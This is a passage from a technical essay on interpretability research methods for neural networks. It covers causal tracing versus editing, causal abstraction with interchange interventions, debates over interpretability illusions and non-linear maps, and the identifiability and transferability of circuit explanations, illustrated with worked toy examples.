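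The point about specialisation is the strongest of these. If evolution has shaped an area for recognising faces, "face area" may be close to a correct description, which "Donkey Kong transistor" never could be. However, redundancy and rewiring make it harder to learn from removing parts of a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, which are more complicated.

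Like the chip, an artificial network can repeat its computations exactly, and one language model can perform thousands of tasks depending on the prompt, much as one chip runs many programs. But training shapes the network's units to reduce errors on particular data, so some may specialise as brain areas do. If removing a unit harms only one of the tasks tested, the unit could specialise in that task or be part of a general operation that the other tasks did not need.

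### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers change it. The paper used causal tracing to locate facts. For example, a model might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives this answer, then restore the original activations in one part of the network at a time. They treat the layers where this best recovers "Seattle" as the location of the fact. To edit the fact, they change a layer's parameters so that the model names a different city.

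Hase and colleagues found that the tracing result for a fact did not show which layer would be best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers other than those where tracing had placed the fact. They also tried several variants of the editing task. In one, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

The two interventions change different things. In the notation introduced at the start, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), tracing replaces the activation aₖ during a single run, while editing replaces the function fₖ for every future input. A network with two layers shows why the results can diverge:

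a₁ = lookup(question)

a₂ = a₁

Suppose the number 7 stands for Paris and 12 for Rome. The first layer outputs 7 for both "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Louvre?", and the second layer only copies that output. After the question is scrambled, restoring either layer's original activation brings back "Paris", so tracing gives both layers the same score.

Someone could make the network answer that the capital of France is Rome by changing the entry for that question in the first layer. They could also make the second layer turn every 7 (Paris) into a 12 (Rome), but then the network would also place the Louvre in Rome. The two edits have different side effects, which tracing does not measure. The second edit would change the answer even though the second layer never stored the fact, so a successful edit does not show where a fact was stored.

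The same caution applies to maps of which parameters in a network support which abilities. If changing a set of parameters destroys an ability, those parameters may perform the central step, or they may only carry information to and from it. Such maps can also be more reliable for groups of neurons than for single ones, as in the pruning study described earlier, so a researcher might identify a region of the parameters that matters for reasoning without knowing what any neuron in it does.

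### What a statement of function adds

Engineers describe the adding circuit in a microprocessor by what it takes in, what operation it performs and what the rest of the chip does with the result. A one-bit adder takes two digits, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and a carry c from the column to the right. It computes

sum = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of them are 1, otherwise 0

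The sum becomes one digit of the result, and the carry goes to the next column. This description applies to any program that adds, including untested ones. It also predicts the effects of specific faults. For example, if the carry is stuck at 0, 1 + 1 gives 0, but 1 + 2 still gives 3 because 01 + 10 in binary needs no carry.

Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard for a description of a component's function, which is that someone could use it to build a synthetic replacement. An effect size cannot meet this standard, because knowing that removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points gives no indication of what a replacement should compute.

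Activity that matches a proposed operation is also not enough to show that a component performs it, because many quantities correlate with a task's inputs and outputs. *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?* describes a test by Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, who built a model of decision-making that never calculates the value of each available action. Standard analyses still found significant signs of "action values" in the model's activity.

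A component's role in the whole is harder to define than its input or operation, because a component has many effects and only some seem to be its function. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. On one philosophical view, pumping is its function because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood. *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?* uses this view to argue that scientists should consider what a system developed to do. Someone who mistook a lightbulb for a heater could measure its heat accurately and still misunderstand how it works.

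Critics reply that biologists often assign functions without knowing a part's history, and that what a system computes now should depend on what its parts do now. The disagreement matters in networks because a unit's history and present role can differ, as may be true of the selective units that Ranadive and colleagues suspect are left over from early training. On the historical view, such a unit might still have the function of detecting a class, even if removing it from the finished network changes almost nothing. To explain the finished network's answers, we need the unit's present role, and its history is mainly useful for forming hypotheses about that role.

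## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

To establish what a part of a network does, researchers need a precise claim about its role and an experiment that could prove the claim wrong. Causal abstraction is the most developed proposal for supplying both. Researchers write down an algorithm the network might follow, match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

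*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a practical method. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed the theory further and showed that it covers ablation, activation patching and many other methods. The paper compares an abstraction to assembly code, which omits the details of the hardware that runs it but still describes the process exactly.

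### An algorithm, a map and a swap

The algorithm is written as a structural causal model, with a few variables and an equation for each. The network is a second, much larger causal model. A map between them, called an alignment, assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of units and translates that group's activations into a value of the variable. The alignment ignores all other units.

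Let τ be the translation for the whole network, and let ω(i) be the change to the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Researchers can then change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm, and they will get the same values either way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not show where the network represents each variable. The location comes from the further requirement that every variable have a separate group of units.

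In practice, researchers test the equation with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the activations of one group of units into a run on another input, the base. This is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm specifies beforehand what the output should be after the swap. The copied activations always come from real inputs, so the test covers fewer cases than the definition does.

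### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm is

P = a + b

output = P + c

For the base input (1, 2, 3), P is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), P is 4 + 5 = 9. Setting P to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of the network holds P, copying its activations from the source run to the base run must change the network's answer from 6 to 12.

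One correct answer is weak evidence, however. Each number in this source is three larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds six. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

| What the copied part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
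| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even tests with many different sources can't distinguish a part that holds P from one that holds a and b separately, before the network has added them. Both would pass every such test, because the output depends only on the sum of a and b. To find out whether the network has already added them, researchers could check whether inputs that begin with 4 and 5 produce the same activations in that part as inputs that begin with 3 and 6.

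The test does exclude the unit with no outgoing connections, because copying its activation would leave the answer at 6.

### Scoring the match

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps tested

A score of 100% means that the algorithm predicted the result of every swap tested. A part with no effect can still score above 0%, because some swaps should change nothing, and this baseline depends on the task. If a, b, a′ and b′ are random digits from 0 to 9, then a + b equals a′ + b′ 6.7% of the time, so a part with no effect would score 6.7% in a network that always adds correctly. In a task with yes-or-no answers, it would score 50% if half the swaps should change the answer.

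Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of negations and words such as "every" and "some". A version of BERT got 88% right on new examples, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%. The proposed algorithm compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. For each intermediate result, such as the relation between the two sentences' objects, the researchers ran swaps between every possible pair from a set of 1,000 examples. They then looked for the largest subset in which every swap worked in both directions.

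BERT had a sizeable set for nearly every intermediate result, and the LSTM's sets were much smaller. Using probes, the researchers found the relation between the objects almost everywhere they looked, but swaps showed that it affected the answer in only a few places. These results are good evidence that BERT uses some of the proposed intermediate results. They do not show that BERT follows the whole algorithm, because the researchers tested each intermediate result separately and each explanation holds only for the examples in its set.

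The test can also give a clearly negative result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit addition, using pairs of problems in which changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The best candidates in two versions of a model gave the predicted answer for only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. This counts against those candidates, but the models might still represent the carry elsewhere or in a form the search could not find.

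### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Causal abstraction resembles an account of explanation that philosophers developed largely from biology and neuroscience. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as parts and activities organized so that they regularly produce a certain change. To explain how one neuron signals to another, for example, a biologist names the parts (such as channels and transmitter molecules), says what they do, and describes their arrangement and the order in which they act. In the addition algorithm, the variables correspond to parts, the equations to activities, and the order of the two steps to organization, whereas a map of components to tasks supplies only the parts.

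Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism more simply, as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. They note that interpretability researchers often use "mechanistic" more loosely, for any attempt to reverse-engineer a network.

Craver later proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Neuroscientists carry out the first half of the test with lesions and stimulation, and the second by recording from the brain during a task. In the addition network, researchers can copy activations into the part and see whether the answer changes, then change the input numbers and see whether the part's activity changes. A unit fails the test if it has no outgoing connections, because changing it can't affect the answer, or if it is equally active for every input, because nothing the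 network does changes it.

Critics object that the two halves are not independent experiments. Researchers can make the whole behave differently only by changing its input or its parts, so they never intervene on the whole alone.

For networks, a more practical limit is that the test shows that a component is involved in a task but not what it does. A transistor in a processor's subtraction circuit could pass the test for Donkey Kong, since removing it stops the game and running the game changes its activity. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the output must change to the specific value the algorithm predicts.

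### Choosing the variables

Researchers also have to decide which parts of the network may stand for a variable. The options that Mueller and colleagues compare in their survey rest on different assumptions:

| Part of the network | Assumption | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | The information passes through this layer | There are few to test | A layer holds many kinds of information |
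| Single unit | The variable has a unit to itself | Researchers can test every unit | Many units respond to unrelated things |
| Attention head | One head carries the variable | Heads show how information moves between words | Most heads have several roles |
| Group of units | The variable occupies whole units | A group can capture units that work together | n units form 2ⁿ groups |
| Direction or subspace | The variable is a weighted mixture of activations | It can capture information spread over many units | There are infinitely many, so researchers need a search procedure |
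| Sparse autoencoder feature | The variable matches a feature the autoencoder has learned | Researchers need no hypothesis in advance | Training finds features without testing their effects |
| Non-linear feature | Some function of the activations recovers the variable | It can capture patterns that no direction can | A flexible enough function may fit anything |

A small example shows why directions can succeed where single units fail. Suppose the addition network stores P and c across two units:

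h₁ = 0.6P − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8P + 0.6c

It then computes its output as −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals P + c. The units are at (−0.6, 4.2) for the base (1, 2, 3) and at (0.6, 10.8) for the source (4, 5, 6). Copying h₁ alone gives an output of 5.76, and copying h₂ alone gives 15.24. Neither unit holds P, but the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) does. To copy activity along a direction, researchers use

patched = base + (p_source − p_base) × v

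where p, the position along the direction, is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of v. Here p is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. The patched activations are (3, 9), and the output is exactly 12.

Researchers find such directions with distributed alignment search. This method rotates the activations of both runs, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back, as described in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The method still assumes that variables are linear. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis share this assumption, because they too represent each feature as a position along a line.

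### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search selects directions for producing the predicted output, so it may find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that copies a number x to its output through three units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

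The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ tracks x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but never changes. Suppose we copy activity along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to hold x, although the network never uses it to carry x. The difference copied between the runs comes from h₁, but it changes the output by moving h₂ to a value it never normally takes.

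Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the recipient, and searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names. At layer 8, they searched both the feed-forward part, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, so a reduction above 100% means the wrong name led on average.

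| What the researchers copied | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the feed-forward direction cannot affect the output, because the layer maps it to zero. The layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect. For the residual stream, the researchers treated as disconnected the part that the three attention heads mainly responsible for the answer could not read.

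Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward part but little of it in the residual stream. The researchers' search found an effective direction even after they replaced the feed-forward parameters with random numbers. They argue that dormant pathways also explain how Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

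In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally change activations in ways that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation may also have a disconnected part. In the copying network, they remove the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

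This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5, so we cannot use this small network to tell whether the test works.

Two other points in the reply are stronger. First, the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% of sentences right. Wu and colleagues would call that a failed search, and note that successful ones have reached about 85%. Second, they criticize an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence of how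 the model recalls facts.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Several components in GPT-2 often contribute to the same task, so they consider a 46.7% reduction from one component important even if it rarely changes the answer. They also tested the directions for name order on new names and sentence templates, so the criticism about training and testing on the same pair does not apply to that result.

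The most convincing evidence against the feed-forward direction is that copying all the activations there did not shift the model toward the wrong name at all. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two real signals might cancel each other out in that layer, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every layer where a misleading direction exists. The two teams agree on much of the data. Wu and colleagues also found accuracy of about 4% in the feed-forward part and about 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places such as the residual stream, through which all the information at a given word must pass, and confirming the result with other experiments.

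### Flexible maps that fit random networks

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer gives each input different activations, so no information about the input disappears.
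- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce every possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The idea behind the result is that a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them and assign it the value of P that the algorithm would compute. If the answer after a swap should be 12, the map can select activations that make the later layers output 12. The output then matches the prediction because the map computes the sum, whether or not the network uses the proposed algorithm.

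The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to determine whether the lists were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had already combined the two results. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

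The researchers also tested Pythia language models on sentences about two names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps could also match an algorithm for it to smaller models. They matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. These random networks do not solve the task, so the proof does not cover them, and the evidence about them is only experimental.

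Flexible maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. In the language models, maps trained on one set of names also failed on sentences with other names, apparently because they had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. But testing on new inputs may not catch every such map, since the maps for the equality task did work on new examples.

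### The case for restricting the map

Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start of training. A score that is equally high before and after training cannot show what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear maps, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps may also have learned part of the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

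The restriction would be a mistake if networks stored important variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that do so when they repeat sequences of symbols, but reports no known example of such a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Brain researchers also usually look for linear relationships between recordings and the variables of a model. Some consider this too permissive and others too restrictive, and they can rarely settle the disagreement by swapping activity between two trials.

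Researchers can make the choice less arbitrary by fitting the same kind of map to copies of the network with random weights, as with probes, and by testing on inputs that differ from those used in training. Even if the trained network fits much better than the copies, several algorithms may fit it equally well.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that mimics the variable researchers are looking for. More flexible maps increase this risk, for example by making the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. But simple rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that need more flexibility. The paper therefore recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and checking whether the pathways they reveal are real.

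## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Even if an algorithm passes every interchange test, other algorithms may pass them too. Statisticians dealt with this problem long before interpretability researchers did, and their terms help state it exactly.

### Estimands, equivalence classes and identifiability

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to measure. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. One estimand is how accurately a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. Another is how much the refusal rate changes when researchers alter those activations.

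An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class. The two causal models compared earlier, in which Y = X + U and either Z = X + Y + V or Z = 2X + W, form such a class given only observational data. If these are the only candidates, the effect of X on Z is identifiable, because raising X by one raises Z by two in both models. The effect of Y on Z is not identifiable, because Y affects Z only in the first model.

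Several theories of a mental process can predict the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychologists turned to brain imaging partly to get more evidence for choosing between them. Interpretability researchers likewise moved from studying inputs and outputs to studying activations, but looking inside a network does not guarantee a single explanation either.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

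In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

The study used two kinds of search. The circuit-first search started by finding circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections that reproduce the behaviour when everything else is removed. The next step was to work out which logical operations each unit in a circuit could be performing. The search found 85 circuits that never made a mistake. On average, there were 535.8 ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's units, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

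The algorithm-first search started from two ways of computing XOR, "at least one input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". It then looked for units that matched the steps of each algorithm. Both algorithms achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

A circuit from another network of the same size shows why there are so many readings. One of its units is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. The unit computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as "true", and "neither" if the threshold is 0.321. A later unit can be read as computing "not both, or neither" or as copying "not both". These readings differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no input can produce.

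The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the disagreement, because many readings differ only in where they set a cutoff or in what would happen in a case that cannot occur. Interchange interventions narrowed the choice much further. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR in this second network, and only four matched. Two of the four are the same formula with "true" and "false" swapped in the intermediate steps, and the other two add a redundant step. The test did not settle the location, since either of two units could serve as "at least one input is true". In the main example, however, two genuinely different algorithms passed.

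The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. These are the medians for networks trained on a single logical operation, leaving out networks where the search found nothing:

| Units in each hidden layer | Readings of circuits | Placements of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the count included only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

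Networks that had to learn several operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, as expected if spare capacity is part of the cause. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms but did not eliminate the ambiguity. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation had several explanations.

### Different circuits in the same language model

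These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but they argue that anyone who thinks so should show why the problem would disappear. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run the same search several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" was D. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They ran the search three times for each model on each of five sets of words, which produced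 75 circuits.

The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found with one set of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the sets achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

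Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their result to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can perform the same function. On this evidence, a claim about what the model computes could still hold if a different circuit performed the task, but not a claim that the task depends on one particular set of connections.

Other studies suggest that the variation is not always harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Component size also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components stayed much the same across inputs but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but changed with the inputs.

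### Explanations as answers to causal questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a common form for all such studies. An explanation is a simplified model of the network that should give the same answers as the network to certain questions. Researchers have to choose three things:

- μ, a distribution over questions, such as "What is the output if this unit is set to 0?" It specifies which questions matter and how much.
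- E, the set of explanations they are willing to consider, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- D, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the best explanation is the one in E with the lowest L. The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that minimum, up to differences that the researchers have declared unimportant in advance.

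Existing measures fit this form. For a probe, the question is which label goes with an activation, E contains the linear classifiers, and D counts mistakes. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when every swap has equal weight, so an accuracy of 92% means an expected error of 0.08. Even when one explanation has a high accuracy, others may have an error that is as low or lower.

Under the framework, anyone can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but they must report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

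The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which also occur in brain research:

| Failure | What goes wrong | In a network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Too little data or a faulty analysis gives a wrong answer | Uncorrected correlations with sentiment in an untrained BERT | Active voxels in a dead salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation in E fits poorly | Using a linear map for a variable stored non-linearly | Subtracting two conditions when the extra mental process changes the rest of the task |
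| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two units that can each produce the output alone | Two causal diagrams that fit the same data on the amygdala, the hippocampus and memory |
| Mismatch with the claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | Citing a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses the information | Reading a stronger blood signal as higher oxygen use |

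Larger samples and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and considering more explanations can lead to a better fit. Comparison with random networks reveals many mismatches. None of these methods helps to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

Non-identifiability has two sources. With probes and sparse autoencoders, the problem is usually that E is so large that many of its members fit the same data, and the remedy is to restrict E. With ablations and circuits, the problem is usually overdetermination, meaning that the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, and the remedy is to ask more questions.

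### Why the A-or-B network has three circuits

The earlier network with two redundant units, in which A and B both copy the input X and the output is "A or B", shows how more questions can help. There are four possible circuits: the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. A circuit predicts the output by holding every unit outside it at 0 and ignoring any intervention on those units. These are the predictions:

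| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the only question is what the network outputs for a given input, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have an expected error of zero, so the evidence does not single out one of them.

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only complete description of the network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied because they are the same size. Any other rule that treats the units alike also leaves them tied, because swapping the names A and B turns one circuit into the other without changing the network.

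Intervening on single units does identify one circuit, {A, B}. When X = 0 and B is set to 1, the network outputs 1 but {A} predicts 0, which rules out {A}. Setting A to 1 instead rules out {B} in the same way. If both inputs are equally likely and μ gives equal weight to five questions (no intervention, A set to 0 or 1, and B set to 0 or 1), the expected error is 0.7 for the empty circuit, 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B} and 0 for {A, B}.

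Even the single ablation that made A look unimportant would be enough to refute {A}, the claim that A alone produces the output. If {A} were true, removing A when X = 1 would turn the output to 0, but the output stays the same.

When some explanation in E answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but cannot enlarge it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who cannot separate them report the whole set. Here, they would report that either unit is sufficient instead of presenting {A} as the circuit.

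### Which variables can be recovered

So far, the units were given, and the question was which of them matter. Researchers looking for concepts in a network also have to find the variables. To do this, Joshi and colleagues draw on causal representation learning, which studies when hidden causal variables can be recovered from the data they produce.

The field assumes that some variables c, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, generate the observations x through an unknown function, x = g(c). The aim is to recover c up to harmless differences, usually the order and scale of the variables. Without further assumptions or more varied data, this is impossible. An autoencoder, for example, learns an encoder r and a decoder q that make

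‖x − q(r(x))‖²

as small as possible. Suppose that it has learned one number s for sentiment and another, t, for topic. A second autoencoder could store s + t and s − t instead. Its decoder can undo the mixing, so it reproduces x equally well, but neither of its numbers stands for sentiment. A preference for sparse activity rules out some of these alternatives but does not guarantee a unique solution.

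Varied data can help single out one explanation. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are diverse enough, these autoencoders provably recover the changing concepts up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the autoencoders cannot separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to distinguishing a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same, which requires a magnet.

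How precisely the underlying variables must be recovered depends on the purpose. A linear classifier works as well with s + t and s − t as with s and t. Steering a model's sentiment without changing the topic requires directions that separate sentiment from topic, although sentiment may occupy several dimensions. Editing a single piece of knowledge may require finding the individual variable.

These guarantees don't show that the network uses the variables. Even a perfectly recovered variable could have no effect on the output, like the unit with no outgoing connections, so researchers would have to intervene on it to find out. The guarantees also hold only if their assumptions do, and nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check those assumptions against.

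### When a result should carry over to new inputs

A causal effect measured on one set of inputs may differ on another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal finding from one setting remains valid in another. In the simplest case, the effect depends only on the kind of input, and the new setting contains the same kinds in different proportions:

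effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on kind z) × (new share of kind z)

Suppose ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on computer code and 2 points on prose. The average loss is 11 points on an equal mixture of the two, and it should be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points on a mixture with 90% prose. This weighted average cannot predict the effect on poetry, which nobody tested, or on a model that has had further training.

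Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. They ask whether such criteria could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. For refusal, they would accept an intervention as evidence that changing a layer changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model.

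Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a clear case of an effect that did not transfer. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then usually preferred "Simba". Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

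Yavuz then tested the same 12 neurons on other two-step questions, using activations from the first step of those questions. The table gives the median reduction in the right answer's lead over the intermediate answer, as a multiple of the original lead. A value above 1 means the model switched to the intermediate answer.

| Model | Question used to choose the neurons | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
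| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.82 | 0.11 |

The effects did carry over to rewordings of the same question. The results count against the claim that these neurons hold the intermediate answer in two-step questions generally, but not against the narrower claim that they matter for this question. Even there, the neurons were not unique, since in 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 made the model switch, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause the switch. These figures are rough because the study covers only 10 or 11 questions per model.

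An effect that does carry over to new questions can still be misinterpreted. In a fourth model, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The right answer's lead depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

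### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. Finding several explanations that fit the evidence does not refute this view, since the network may have one true algorithm even if the evidence doesn't show which it is. But realists who claim to have found it need evidence against the alternatives, so realists have the most reason to care about identifiability. They also have to specify how detailed the algorithm should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that changing the level of abstraction produces different interpretations of the same circuit, though these need not conflict.

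When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose between them by simplicity or other virtues, and some researchers have proposed such criteria for interpretability. These criteria help rule out needlessly complicated explanations, such as the XOR formulas with a redundant step. They are less convincing when the candidates are nearly equal, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves just one more unit. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and in the A-or-B network it favoured an incomplete one.

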